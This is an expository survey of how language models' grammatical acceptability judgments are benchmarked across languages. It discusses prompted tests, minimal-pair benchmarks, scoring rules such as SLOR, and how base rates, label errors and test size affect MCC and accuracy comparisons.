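On the in-domain English sentences, all eight models scored close together, between 0.63 and 0.74, and GPT-4o was behind the much smaller Qwen2.5-32B. The Chinese scores ranged more widely, from 0.45 to 0.71, so the English scores are little help in choosing a model for Chinese.

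The models did much better on Japanese journal examples than on those from textbooks and handbooks, and better on machine-generated Russian than on sentences from linguists and exams. Xing and colleagues point out that the best prompted models beat fine-tuned ones on the journal and machine-generated sentences, and see this as evidence of strong generalisation. But the prompted models had not been fine-tuned on any of these sources, so the term "out-of-domain" doesn't really apply to them, and the differences between their scores across sources must come from the sentences and labels.

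The Japanese human scores support this explanation. Individual native speakers scored 0.384 against the textbook and handbook labels and 0.653 against the journal labels, from which Someya and colleagues had removed the disputed cases. GPT-4o scored 0.405 and 0.660, so it agreed with the labels about as well as a native speaker did, although the people and the model judged somewhat different samples. GPT-4o's English score was 0.26 higher than its score on Japanese textbooks and handbooks but almost the same as its score on Japanese journals.

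DeepSeek-R1-32B and QwQ-32B-Preview are reasoning models based on Qwen2.5-32B, and they write out a chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek-R1-32B scored lower than Qwen2.5-32B on all seven tests, and QwQ-32B-Preview scored lower on five. On the Danish DaLA, the two reasoning models also had the lowest scores of the six models that Barmina and colleagues prompted. Xing and colleagues describe how a reasoning model rejected "Mary listens to the Grateful Dead, she gets depressed". CoLA's labels record whether a sentence is possible English, and it labels this one acceptable because it can mean that she gets depressed whenever she listens to them. The model's chain of thought included the possibility that informal writing allows such sentences, but the model rejected this one because only a comma joins its two clauses.

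The most discouraging results come from Beauchemin and Khoury, who tested open models with about 7 billion parameters in eight languages, without examples in the prompt. In English, Italian, Russian and Chinese, no test score was above 0.08. Even Lucie, a model optimised for French, was less accurate on their Quebec French corpus than a program that accepts every sentence. They conclude that the models do not seem to have learned to judge sentences in pretraining.

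Their method makes this conclusion doubtful. They used Hugging Face's zero-shot classification tool, which is designed for models trained to decide whether one statement follows from another. If the tool is used with an ordinary text-generating model without that training, it adds an output layer with random weights, so the answers are close to random regardless of the model's ability. The paper describes no additional training that would have avoided this problem. In contrast, the chat version of Baichuan2, an older model with 13 billion parameters, scored 0.37 in English and 0.34 in Chinese when Zhang and colleagues prompted it without examples.

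### Hard sentences in thirty languages

For *M-GATE*, three professional linguists per language wrote sentences intended to mislead models. One published example is the Fijian "Keitou sa kana na ika ka siwa e na mataka" ("We ate the fish that was caught in the morning"). It is wrong because "kana" ("eat") is used without an object, and this sentence has one, so it needs "kania". Correct sentences can mislead too. tcworld's *How well do AI models really master different languages?* gives an English example, "Everything I told you is what I thought I had said I would".

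The linguists tested each sentence on five models, including GPT-4o, and could submit it only if at least two misjudged it. The other two linguists for that language then checked it, and about 83% of the sentences passed. The final set has 50 sentences with an error and 50 without for each language, mostly the hardest of those that passed.

They tested 53 models between March and July 2026, many of them with several reasoning settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 had the highest average MCC, at 0.36. Even with each model at its best setting, 29 of the 53 scored at or below chance. According to tcworld, the leaderboard later grew to 70 models, with Gemini 3.1 Pro still first for grammar.

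These are the results for four models in eight languages, listed by their share of Common Crawl:

| Language | Share of pages | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5, high reasoning | Grok 4.20, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41% | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.26 | −0.15 |
| German | 6.0% | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Japanese | 5.7% | −0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Icelandic | 0.04% | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
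| Kyrgyz | 0.01% | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Kinyarwanda | 0.003% | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Dzongkha | 0.0001% | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Fijian | 0.0001% | −0.22 | −0.17 | −0.46 | 0.24 |

The builders divide the languages into three groups of ten by how well resourced they are. From the best- to the worst-resourced group, Gemini averaged 0.38, 0.40 and 0.31, and Claude Fable 5 averaged 0.40, 0.42 and 0.24. They warn against comparing grammar scores between languages, because each set contains the hardest sentences its linguists could find. The score for Japanese could be low because the Japanese linguists were good at fooling the panel. With only 100 sentences per language, chance can also move an MCC by nearly 0.2 in either direction, so the gap between Gemini and Claude in Dzongkha may not reflect a real difference.

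tcworld quotes one of the builders, Tomáš Burkert, saying that some of the most capable models do worse than random guessing in certain languages. This is true of these sentences, but it follows largely from how the builders chose them. If every sentence has already misled at least two models, other models with similar habits will also get most of them wrong. GPT-4o was on the panel and scored −0.17 in Icelandic, compared with 0.41 on the Icelandic sentences in MELA.

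The same effect distorts the ranking. Mistral Large 3 scored exactly 0 in 29 of the 30 languages, almost certainly because it gave the same answer to every sentence. It still ranks above GPT-5.4 without reasoning, which averaged −0.16, though GPT-5.4 scored 0.68 on an easier set of 541 sentences from the same linguists. A model can reach the middle of this ranking without judging the sentences, so the Mistral models' position in the upper half is weak support for *M-GATE*'s claim that grammatical and translation ability can differ.

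On the easier set, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94, Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.91, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning 0.90 and Claude Fable 5 0.89. This set hardly separates the leading models, unlike the hard set. The scores are probably too high, because the builders excluded every sentence that misled more than one of the five panel models, which biased the set towards easy sentences. They nevertheless present the scores as results for typical errors without adversarial selection.

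Reasoning helped most models on the hard sentences. GPT-5.5's score rose from −0.07 without reasoning to 0.18 with reasoning set to high. Part of such a gain may come from the model no longer making the same mistakes as the panel. A few models did worse with reasoning. Grok 4.20 fell from 0.20 to −0.03 and Mistral Small 4 from 0.06 to −0.22. Their replies were readable, so the drops came from worse judgements.

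Answers to the hard sentences were also unstable. The main results use a temperature of 0, at which the model always chooses the most probable next word. When the builders ran each model three times at its default temperature, its best and worst accuracy in a language typically differed by 22 percentage points. They would have expected a difference of about 10 points from random variation in a test of this size.

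Overall, models accepted bad sentences somewhat more often than they rejected good ones. A bias towards answering "yes" would have had the opposite effect, because "yes" meant that there was an error. *M-GATE* suggests that models accept errors that are common in their training text, and many of the test errors are ones that native speakers often make. For example, one Czech sentence uses the dative after "vyvarovat se" ("avoid"), which requires the genitive, because speakers confuse it with a similar verb. Like the labels in the Quebec French corpus, those in *M-GATE* follow official language authorities, so some "errors" may sound fine to many speakers, but there is no human score to show how many of them do.

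### Does a wrong answer show missing grammar?

Critics of prompting argue that language models, like people, may be able to use a language well without being able to answer questions about its grammar. A prompt elicits an explicit statement about a sentence, while the probabilities a model gives to words show more directly what it has learned about the language. According to *M-GATE*, Hu and Levy found in 2023 that yes-or-no questions understate models' linguistic knowledge compared with measuring probabilities directly. ChatGPT's score in Chinese rose from chance to 0.43 after it was given one example, which also shows that a model can fail the test without lacking the knowledge.

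One reply is that linguists also ask people for explicit judgements, so a prompt gives the model the same task as the speakers whose judgements became the labels. This is a good reason to compare their answers, but it doesn't show that the answers come from the same kind of knowledge. A model's training text also contains many rules about correct writing, and the model may apply those instead, as in the sentence about the Grateful Dead.

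*M-GATE* gives the more practical reply that people who use a model to check a text will ask it questions and never see its probabilities. For those users, a wrong answer is a failure whatever the model knows. That justifies prompting as a test of a grammar checker, and *M-GATE* accordingly describes its scores as a measure of prompted error detection, not of underlying competence.

Probabilities aren't always the better measure. In a preliminary experiment in Mandarin, also reported in *M-GATE*, Hu and Levy tested models on choosing between sentences. Accuracy was about 0.6 with direct probabilities and 0.8 with prompts. Hu and Levy suspect that models optimised for English assign poor probabilities to Chinese sentences without context. In a Chinese word-prediction task, direct measurement did better than prompting, as it had in English.

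If the result for Chinese sentences holds for other models, the choice of method could change the apparent gap between languages. Comparing probabilities would underestimate the models' ability in Chinese, while prompting might underestimate their ability in English. Testing the same sentences with both methods in each language would show how much of a gap depends on the method.

Correct judgements are stronger evidence about a model's grammatical knowledge than wrong ones. If a model reliably separates acceptable from unacceptable sentences that it has not seen before, and only the violation of a rule distinguishes the unacceptable ones, it must have some information about that rule. If it fails, the researcher has to rule out a misunderstood question, a bias towards one answer and a disputed label before concluding that the model lacks this information.

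## Comparing probabilities within sentence pairs

Minimal pairs are the main alternative to CoLA-style corpora. Testing a model on them requires neither training sentences nor a prompt, but the researcher needs the probabilities the model gives to both sentences in a pair. For this reason, *QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 open models on Quebec French but no private ones. Systems such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the prompted tests, are missing from results of this kind.

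### When the scoring rule picks the winner

Researchers usually add the logarithms of probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. These logarithms are negative, and a value closer to 0 means a more probable word. Take the pair "The geese fly south" and "The geese flies south", and suppose the tokeniser keeps "fly" whole but cuts "flies" into "fl" and "ies". With invented values, the calculation might look like this:

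| Sentence | The | geese | fly or fl | ies | south | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The geese fly south | −2.0 | −9.0 | −3.0 | | −4.0 | −18.0 |
| The geese flies south | −2.0 | −9.0 | −5.0 | −0.5 | −4.0 | −20.5 |

The acceptable sentence has the higher total, so the model passes. But dividing each total by the number of tokens gives −4.5 for the acceptable sentence and −4.1 for the unacceptable one, so the model fails. The piece "ies" is almost certain after "fl", so it raises the unacceptable sentence's average without making the sentence more acceptable. Dividing by the number of words, which is four in both sentences, would make the model pass again.

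Totals have the opposite weakness, because every extra token lowers them. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) compared totals in 101 languages in *MultiBLiMP 1.0* and found that models were more likely to fail when the tokeniser split the correct verb into more tokens than the wrong one.

A third rule, the syntactic log-odds ratio or SLOR, also corrects for how common the tokens are:

$$\text{SLOR}(s) = \frac{\log P_{\text{model}}(s) - \log P_{\text{freq}}(s)}{|s|}$$

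Here |*s*| is the number of tokens, and *P*<sub>freq</sub> is the product of their relative frequencies, regardless of order. If the logarithm of this product were −33 for the acceptable sentence about geese and −38 for the other, their SLOR scores would be 15/4 = 3.75 and 17.5/5 = 3.50, so the model would pass.

Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026), in *BLiMP-RO*, show how much the rule matters with real models. They scored the same 508 Romanian test items in four ways. RoGPT2 and RoBERT are pretrained Romanian models, and the third model learned from only a million words of captions from children's videos. The figures are percentages of correct choices:

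| Model | Total | Per token | Per word | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoGPT2 | 93.9 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| RoBERT | 92.5 | 90.7 | 91.9 | 92.3 |
| GPT-2, trained on captions | 53.0 | 64.9 | 55.1 | 64.6 |

RoGPT2 is slightly ahead of RoBERT when sentences are compared by their totals and slightly behind under SLOR. The caption model is close to chance on totals but gains almost 12 points with SLOR, while RoGPT2 loses 3.5. No scoring rule is best for every model, and benchmark builders have chosen different ones, so part of the difference between two published scores may come from the rule.

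RoBERT is an encoder that processes a whole sentence at once, so it has no left-to-right probabilities to add up. Researchers instead hide each token in turn, record the probability the model gives it, and add the logarithms of these probabilities. When a word consists of several tokens, the visible ones can make the hidden one easy to guess, so a newer version of the method also hides the tokens that follow it in the same word.

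This kind of score can badly underestimate an encoder. Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues (2024) found in *RuBLiMP* that RemBERT performed close to random guessing on Russian pairs. Yet after fine-tuning, it was among the best multilingual models on both the Russian and the English corpus. Pretraining must have given it useful information about sentences, but its word probabilities hardly reflect that information.

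### How researchers make the pairs

The English benchmark BLiMP, published by Warstadt and others in 2020, made this kind of test standard. A program filled sentence templates with words from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items, producing 1,000 pairs for each of 67 paradigms. A paradigm is a set of pairs that all test the same contrast. The Chinese benchmark CLiMP uses a translation of that vocabulary, with templates from a grammar book and some additions for Chinese constructions.

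Templates make it easy to generate sentence pairs, but the results can be nonsensical and very repetitive. Taktasheva and colleagues examined the Russian part of CLAMS, an earlier set of translated templates for subject-verb agreement. Its 40,100 acceptable sentences contain only 126 different tokens. In a manual check, 20% of the pairs made no sense and 15% did not isolate the intended contrast.

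The Japanese JBLiMP avoids artificial sentences by taking its pairs from articles on syntax. This limits it to 331 pairs for 39 paradigms, or about eight each, so one pair can change a paradigm's score by about 12 percentage points.

To build RuBLiMP, Taktasheva and colleagues edited real sentences from Wikipedia, news and books. An automatic parser marked the grammatical relations in each sentence, and a program then applied rules written by linguists, such as changing the case of a noun after a preposition. Twenty linguistics students checked 2,350 of the 45,000 pairs and judged 94% of those they checked to be valid.

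A model may assign a real sentence a high probability because it saw the sentence in pretraining. Taktasheva and colleagues therefore removed sentences that any of 25 models seemed to have seen, judging by how few of the words were very improbable for that model. Accuracy fell by about 7 points on average. Some of this drop may have occurred because the filter also tends to keep sentences with rare words, which are harder for models anyway.

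For *BLiMP-NL*, Suijkerbuijk, Prins and colleagues (2025) wrote ten Dutch sentence pairs by hand for each of 84 paradigms, most of them from a seven-volume grammar. They then used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate 90 more pairs per paradigm from these examples, and checked and corrected every one.

They also used the same word in both versions at the point where the unacceptable one goes wrong. In "Ik haatte mezelf op de middelbare school" ("I hated myself at secondary school"), replacing "ik" with "mijn moeder" ("my mother") makes the sentence unacceptable at "mezelf" ("myself"). A researcher can compare the probability of "mezelf" after the two beginnings without the word's frequency affecting the result. Frequency can affect the comparison in the English pair about geese, because "fly" and "flies" are different words.

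| Benchmark | Language | Pairs | Paradigms | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | English | 67,000 | 67 | templates |
| CLiMP | Chinese | 16,000 | 16 | translated vocabulary and templates |
| JBLiMP | Japanese | 331 | 39 | published examples |
| RuBLiMP | Russian | 45,000 | 45 | edits to real sentences |
| BLiMP-NL | Dutch | 8,400 | 84 | handwritten and machine-drafted |
| QFrBLiMP | Quebec French | 1,761 | 20 | official usage guide |

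Most of these teams had native speakers check at least a sample. Tang and Qu found that replacing the speakers with language models can make a benchmark easier for the models under test.

### Agreement in 101 languages

Writing templates or editing rules for each language takes expert knowledge, so Jumelet and colleagues looked for a procedure that would work in every language. They used treebanks to find subjects and their verbs, and tables of word forms to replace each verb with a form that has the wrong number, person or gender.

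The program first has to check that the altered form is ungrammatical. In the Turkish treebanks, 84% of plural subjects that come before their verb have a singular verb, so making the verb singular does not create an error. The program counts such combinations separately for each word order and uses a statistical test to discard cases where agreement is clearly optional. It keeps uncertain cases, and languages with small treebanks have many of them. The researchers only spot-checked the results.

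MultiBLiMP has at most 100 pairs for each combination of features within each type of agreement in a language, for a total of 128,321 pairs. Some languages have very few, such as Gujarati with 7 and Warlpiri, an Australian language, with 12.

The best large models, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 27 billion, both averaged 90.2%. Their scores depended heavily on a language's share of Common Crawl, a web archive. Both scored about 98% on the best-represented tenth of languages, but Llama scored 81.1% and Gemma 78.3% on the least-represented 60%.

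Model size mattered less. Increasing Llama from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised its average accuracy by only 3.3 points, and no language gained more than 10. The additional training that turns a model into a chatbot lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average, so researchers who test only chat versions may underestimate what models learn in pretraining.

The Goldfish models are much smaller, with 125 million parameters each, and each was trained on a single language. They averaged 93.8% on the 70 languages they cover, compared with 93.2% for Gemma and 92.6% for the larger Llama. They beat the 8-billion-parameter Llama by a statistically significant margin in 39 languages and lost to it in 7.

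### Polarity items in 33 languages

Models that score high on agreement might not do as well on harder parts of grammar. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" and "ever" that usually need a negation or a question. "She does not drink milk anymore" is acceptable, but "She drinks milk anymore" is not. Similarly, the Polish and Turkish words for "nobody" require a negative verb.

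Güven and colleagues found these words in treebanks and reference works, then removed the negation or replaced it with something positive. Their benchmark has 12,866 pairs in 33 languages. These are the average scores of some of the models:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.9% |
| Apertus, 70B | 96.8% |
| Goldfish, 1 GB of text | 94.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 94.6% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 93.5% |
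| Qwen3, 32B | 90.9% |
| Qwen3, 14B | 88.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 88.5% |
| Goldfish, 100 MB of text | 86.5% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 85.4% |

Qwen's 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions and the smaller Llama did about as well as the smallest Goldfish models, which were each trained on only 100 megabytes of text. The Goldfish models trained on a gigabyte did slightly better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The exception was English, where every multilingual model scored at least 98%, while the two Goldfish versions scored 86% and 93%.

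Larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same family, but a small Gemma beat a Qwen eight times its size. A likely reason is the mix of languages in pretraining, since the developers of Gemma and Apertus deliberately covered many languages. The scores of Llama, Qwen and Aya, another multilingual model, rose significantly with a language's share of Common Crawl, while those of Gemma and Apertus did not. Because most developers publish little about their training data, nobody can yet separate the effect of the language mix from other differences between the families.

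The two multilingual benchmarks can be compared language by language. In this table, Goldfish is the version with up to a gigabyte of text:

| Language | Agreement: Llama 8B | Agreement: Gemma 27B | Agreement: Goldfish | Polarity: Llama 8B | Polarity: Gemma 27B | Polarity: Goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.4 | 98.6 | 96.4 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 92.9 |
| German | 98.0 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 97.9 | 99.1 | 94.9 |
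| Russian | 97.4 | 98.5 | 94.5 | 98.4 | 99.6 | 97.3 |
| Dutch | 96.1 | 97.6 | 97.3 | 87.8 | 95.8 | 86.6 |
| Swedish | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.6 | 98.3 | 93.2 |
| Icelandic | 85.3 | 96.0 | 98.4 | 68.1 | 93.6 | 91.5 |

The Icelandic results give the clearest evidence of a weakness in one model, Llama 8B. It scores below both Gemma and the tiny Icelandic model on both tests, although the polarity test has only 47 Icelandic pairs. Since all three models were tested on the same sentences, a difference in difficulty between languages can't explain the gap.

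The low Dutch scores on polarity are harder to interpret. All three models did worse in Dutch than in Russian, but this may just be because the Dutch pairs are more difficult. They come from a specialised dictionary of polarity items, each with its own restrictions, while many of the Russian pairs test a simpler pattern, in which a word like "nobody" needs the negative particle "ne".

Güven and colleagues also tested a 5-gram model, which predicts each word only from the previous four. It got 63% of the pairs right. The multilingual models averaged 94.5% on those pairs and 87.7% on the others, so some of their success may come from familiar word sequences. The gap was 13.1 points for the smallest Gemma model and 2.8 for the largest.

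Sentence length could also have affected the results, because removing "not" shortens the unacceptable sentence, which can raise its probability and make the pair harder. In seven languages, Güven and colleagues compared such pairs with others in which they had replaced a word and kept the length. Most of the models did worse on the shortened pairs, typically by two or three points. Güven and colleagues conclude that length does not distort the results, because the shortened pairs were not systematically easier, but the expected effect of length would be to make them harder. The two groups also contain different constructions, so length may not be the cause of the difference.

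The labels are another source of error. Speakers of 17 languages reviewed samples of up to 30 pairs and found no proper contrast in 30% of the English judgements and 20% of the German ones. "She talks to anyone", for instance, is fine without a negation. Two-thirds of each sample were pairs that models had got most strongly right or wrong, so these figures don't give the error rate of the whole benchmark. The team then corrected or removed the faulty pairs.

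### What detailed tests of one language add

Benchmarks for single languages show much larger differences between phenomena. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) reports that models tested on Japanese scored as low as 17% on dependencies between distant words but at least 85% on argument structure, word forms, noun phrases and ellipsis. Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 17% means that some feature of the unacceptable sentences, such as shorter length or more common words, consistently made them more probable.

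In Russian, models did well on wrongly formed words and worse on reflexive pronouns, negation and tense. One difficult pair contrasted "On nikogda ne hodit v teatr" ("He never goes to the theatre") with a version that replaces "nikogda" ("never") with "kogda-nibud'" ("ever"). Crowdworkers scored above 95% on every paradigm, while some multilingual models scored up to 45 points lower than them on reflexives.

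The Romanian results show a similar pattern. RoGPT2 got 95.5% of the agreement pairs right. It scored 52.8%, little better than chance, on questions that take a word out of an adverbial clause, as in the English "Who did Ana leave because she saw?" RoBERT scored 76.8% on these, and people scored 99.4%.

The Quebec French pairs come from the same language guide as the QFrCoLA corpus. Beauchemin and colleagues found that accuracy rose with model size, but that all the models failed on contrasts that depend on meaning. One paradigm tests the choice between the verb endings "-é" and "-er", which sound the same, so the paradigm measures spelling as much as grammar.

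Model size made no clear difference in Dutch. A Dutch GPT-2 with 774 million parameters was among the best models at 92%, while a 7-billion-parameter model adapted to Dutch scored 91%. *TatBLiMP* (2026), a set of 1,248 sentence pairs in Tatar, a Turkic language with about five million speakers, likewise reports that training on Tatar helped more than adding parameters.

The lowest Dutch scores were for parasitic gaps, as in "Which books did Joris put away without reading?", where "which books" is the object of both verbs. These scores may not reflect a weakness in the models. Suijkerbuijk and colleagues had at least 30 people per experiment rate sentences from 1 to 7, and the supposedly good and bad parasitic gap sentences got almost the same ratings. Linzen and Oseki had failed to replicate a similar contrast in Hebrew. Asking people only to choose the better sentence could make even a very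 small preference look like a firm rule.

These ratings also allow a closer comparison between the model and people than right and wrong answers do. Across the 22 Dutch phenomena, the gap between acceptable and unacceptable sentences in the GPT-2 model's SLOR scores correlated moderately (0.49) with the gap in people's ratings. The model could usually identify the worse sentence of a pair, but among the unacceptable sentences alone, its scores were only weakly related to people's ratings.

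For Romanian, Popa and colleagues had at least 50 speakers choose between the two sentences in each handwritten pair. Two speakers made the same choice 93% of the time, while RoGPT2 matched a speaker's choice 88% of the time and RoBERT 90%. To avoid counting style as a grammatical error, the researchers also kept a separate set of 20 pairs in which both sentences are grammatical but one sounds more natural.

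### Many languages or many phenomena

Comparing sentences within pairs removes much of the effect of vocabulary and length, so languages with very different texts can at least be given the same kind of test. But benchmarks that cover many languages have tested little of each one's grammar. Jumelet and colleagues chose to test agreement because treebanks mark it in the same way across languages. That choice favours Indo-European languages and leaves out Chinese and Japanese, whose verbs don't agree with their subjects in number or person. Swedish verbs don't either, which probably explains why there are only 201 Swedish pairs and why several models got all of them right.

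Agreement is also among the easier phenomena. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) includes it only as a control, because current models already handle it well. On the 28 languages that both multilingual benchmarks cover, six models averaged 94.4% on agreement and 89.7% on polarity items. Gemma 27B did equally well on both phenomena, but OLMo 2, a model trained mostly on English, scored 11 points lower on polarity items.

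In Romanian, monolingual and multilingual models score similarly on agreement but differ more on a wider range of grammar. The monolingual models RoGPT2 and RoBERT and two multilingual models with 7 and 9 billion parameters all scored between 94% and 98% on the agreement pairs from MultiBLiMP. On the handwritten pairs of BLiMP-RO, which cover 50 phenomena, the monolingual models scored 90% and 92% and the multilingual ones 82%. The gap was only 3 to 5 points on another 5,942 pairs for the same phenomena, which Claude Opus 5.5 drafted and people checked. The size of the gap therefore depends on the sentences as well as the grammar they test.

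Even tests of "agreement" differ between benchmarks. Taktasheva and colleagues ran 17 multilingual models on several benchmarks and found that the same model's agreement scores on benchmarks for the same language differed by up to 15 points in English, 20 in Chinese and 35 in Russian.

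## Comparing scores when the test sets differ

Suppose a model scores higher on the Italian corpus than on the Russian one. This happened with RemBERT when Mikhailov and colleagues fine-tuned it in each language. Its MCC was 0.52 in Italian and 0.41 on the in-domain Russian test. RemBERT may have learned more Italian grammar, but the two tests differ in at least five other ways that could produce a gap:

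| Possible cause | Italian test | Russian in-domain test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 84.5% acceptable | 74.5% acceptable | report recall for each label, or balanced accuracy |
| Source and length | linguistics publications; 6 tokens on average | linguistics publications and exam tasks; 11 tokens on average in the whole corpus | compare sentences of similar origin and length |
| Mix of errors | many examples about verb classes, idioms and place | semantic errors in 40.2% of unacceptable sentences | score each type of error separately and weight the types equally in both languages |
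| Doubtful labels | authors' judgements | authors' judgements and exam answers | have native speakers check both sets in the same way |
| Size | 975 sentences, about 150 unacceptable | about 980 sentences, about 250 unacceptable | give confidence intervals |

The way researchers fine-tune a model can also widen or close the gap, as the conflicting results for XLM-R base show.

### The same recall at different base rates

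Suppose a model recognises 90% of acceptable sentences and 60% of unacceptable ones in every language. Its accuracy is the average of these two recalls, weighted by how common each label is. At the Italian base rate of 84.5% acceptable sentences, its accuracy is 0.845 × 0.9 + 0.155 × 0.6 = 0.85.

To calculate the MCC, imagine 2,000 sentences with the same base rate. The model accepts 1,521 of the 1,690 acceptable sentences and wrongly rejects 169. It rejects 186 of the 310 unacceptable ones and wrongly accepts 124:

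$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1521 \times 186 - 124 \times 169}{\sqrt{1645 \times 1690 \times 310 \times 355}} \approx 0.47$$

The same calculation for other corpora gives these results:

| Corpus | Base rate | Accuracy | MCC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaLAJ (Swedish) | 50% | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| CoLA (English) | 70.5% | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| RuCoLA, in-domain (Russian) | 74.5% | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
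| ItaCoLA (Italian) | 84.5% | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls, (0.9 + 0.6) / 2, so the base rate doesn't affect it. This model would score 0.10 higher in Italian than in Swedish on accuracy and 0.05 lower on the MCC, although it is equally good at both.

The MCC falls at the Italian base rate because the model's rejections become less reliable. Nearly half of the 355 sentences it rejects are acceptable, compared with one in seven on a balanced test. As the base rate rises, this model's MCC increases until about 62% of the sentences are acceptable, then falls.

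A stricter model that recognised 60% of acceptable sentences and 90% of unacceptable ones would score lower at the Italian base rate than on a balanced test. Its accuracy would fall from 0.75 to 0.65, and its MCC from 0.52 to 0.36. Accuracy rises with a class's share of the test set if the model recognises that class better than the other, and falls if it recognises it worse. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reports the same rule after comparing 9,261 theoretical combinations of base rate and recall.

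Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give a more extreme example, with recalls of 0.8 and 0.9 for the two classes. When the first class shrinks from half of the cases to one in a thousand, the MCC drops from 0.704 to 0.074, while balanced accuracy stays at 0.85. They conclude that a difference in such scores between test sets does not by itself show a difference between models.

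The base rate doesn't explain why RemBERT scored higher in Italian than in Russian, and correcting for it makes the gap larger. In Mikhailov and colleagues' main experiment, RemBERT had an accuracy of 78.3% and an MCC of 0.40 on the in-domain Russian test, which implies that it accepted about 88% of the acceptable sentences and rejected about half of the unacceptable ones. With those same rates and the Italian base rate, its MCC would have been about 0.36, but its actual Italian MCC was 0.52.

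Balanced accuracy removes only this arithmetic effect. A classifier fine-tuned on mostly acceptable sentences also learns to accept more, which changes its recall on each class. The AUC, which measures how well a model's scores separate the two classes, avoids this problem because it needs no cutoff. In another of Baygin and colleagues' examples, the AUC was 0.866 both when half of the cases were positive and when 1% were. But it requires a score for every sentence, so it doesn't work when a model answers only "yes" or "no".

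Benchmark builders can avoid most of these difficulties by using equal numbers of acceptable and unacceptable test sentences. The 2024 medical comparison found that accuracy, balanced accuracy and the MCC then rank models almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.99. For existing corpora, researchers could publish recall for both acceptable and unacceptable sentences, so that readers could calculate any of these scores. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) proposes a version of the MCC with an adjustable setting. As the setting increases, the score approaches 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. This would make scores less sensitive to the base rate, but only if every team chose the same setting.

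### Source, length and the mix of errors

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of short unacceptable sentences and 60% of long ones, in both Italian and Russian. If 90% of the unacceptable Italian sentences are short but only 30% of the Russian ones are, its overall recall is 78% in Italian and 66% in Russian. Giving short and long sentences equal weight in both languages brings both figures to 70%.

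Such reweighting is harder with real corpora because sentence length correlates with other properties. When Mikhailov and colleagues divided the Russian test sentences into five groups by length, the groups also differed in their sources and errors. A fair comparison would have to match all of these at once, which would leave few sentences in each group. Choosing similar sources from the start would be easier. If both tests came from general syntax textbooks not used in the training sets, models could not gain from having learned patterns specific to one book.

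The effect of the error mix can be estimated from the results of ruRoBERTa, a Russian model. It caught 66.8% of syntactic errors, 44.4% of errors in word form and 37.1% of semantic errors, which gives an overall recall of about 53% with the in-domain mix of errors. If 90% of the errors were syntactic and the other two types made up 5% each, recall would be 64%. If the model still accepted 91.5% of acceptable sentences, as it did on the whole test set, its MCC would rise from 0.49 to 0.58. This increase, from the change in error mix alone, is nearly as large as RemBERT's lead in Italian.

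Reporting each phenomenon separately solves this problem only if the categories match. Trotta and colleagues took some of their nine Italian categories from an annotation scheme for English, and they warn that the syntax of the two languages isn't always equivalent. Their category for subject-verb agreement covers gender as well as number, but English verbs never agree in gender.

### Wrong labels and small test sets

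Even a perfect model loses points when labels are wrong. Suppose it judges every sentence correctly, but one in ten labels is wrong, equally often for acceptable and unacceptable sentences. Its accuracy is 90% at any base rate. Its MCC is 0.80 if half of the sentences are truly acceptable, but only 0.69 if 84.5% are. The same labelling error rate lowers MCC more on a test with mostly acceptable sentences because mislabelled acceptable sentences make up a large share of the few marked unacceptable.

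Nobody knows how many labels are wrong in each corpus, because many of the labels that native speakers disputed belong to borderline sentences. A fair check would be to ask the same number of speakers the same question in each language and publish the share who accepted each sentence. Researchers could then score models on all the sentences and again on only the clear cases. Removing the disputed sentences in only one language would make that language's test easier.

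The size of the test set matters too, especially the number of sentences with the rarer label. If a model catches 60% of the roughly 150 unacceptable Italian sentences, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. The model with recalls of 90% and 60% would have an MCC of about 0.47 ± 0.07 on the Italian test and 0.52 ± 0.06 on the Russian one, at the 95% level. Even if a model were equally good at both, chance could produce a difference of almost 0.10, which is only slightly smaller than RemBERT's lead of 0.11.

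These margins assume that the sentences are independent. Many Italian examples are variants of each other, so a model that misjudges one is likely to misjudge others, and the true uncertainty is greater. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with 700 measurements from ten people. When they counted people instead of measurements, the accuracy was 0.70 with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.93. For the MCC, they recommend the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new test set at random from the old one, with replacement, and recalculates the score. When measurements are related, they resample whole groups. With the Italian corpus, all the variants of an example would be drawn together.

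Scores for single phenomena are often too uncertain to compare. Some phenomena in the Japanese corpus have 12 sentences or fewer. If a model gets 9 out of 12 right, a standard 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from 47% to 91%.

### Dividing by the human score

If people find one test harder than another, it seems fair to divide a model's score by theirs. The Russian ratio would then be 0.93 and the Chinese one 0.91, while in Japanese the best model would be 20% better than people. But the result depends on which human score one uses:

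| Test | Best model | Human score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
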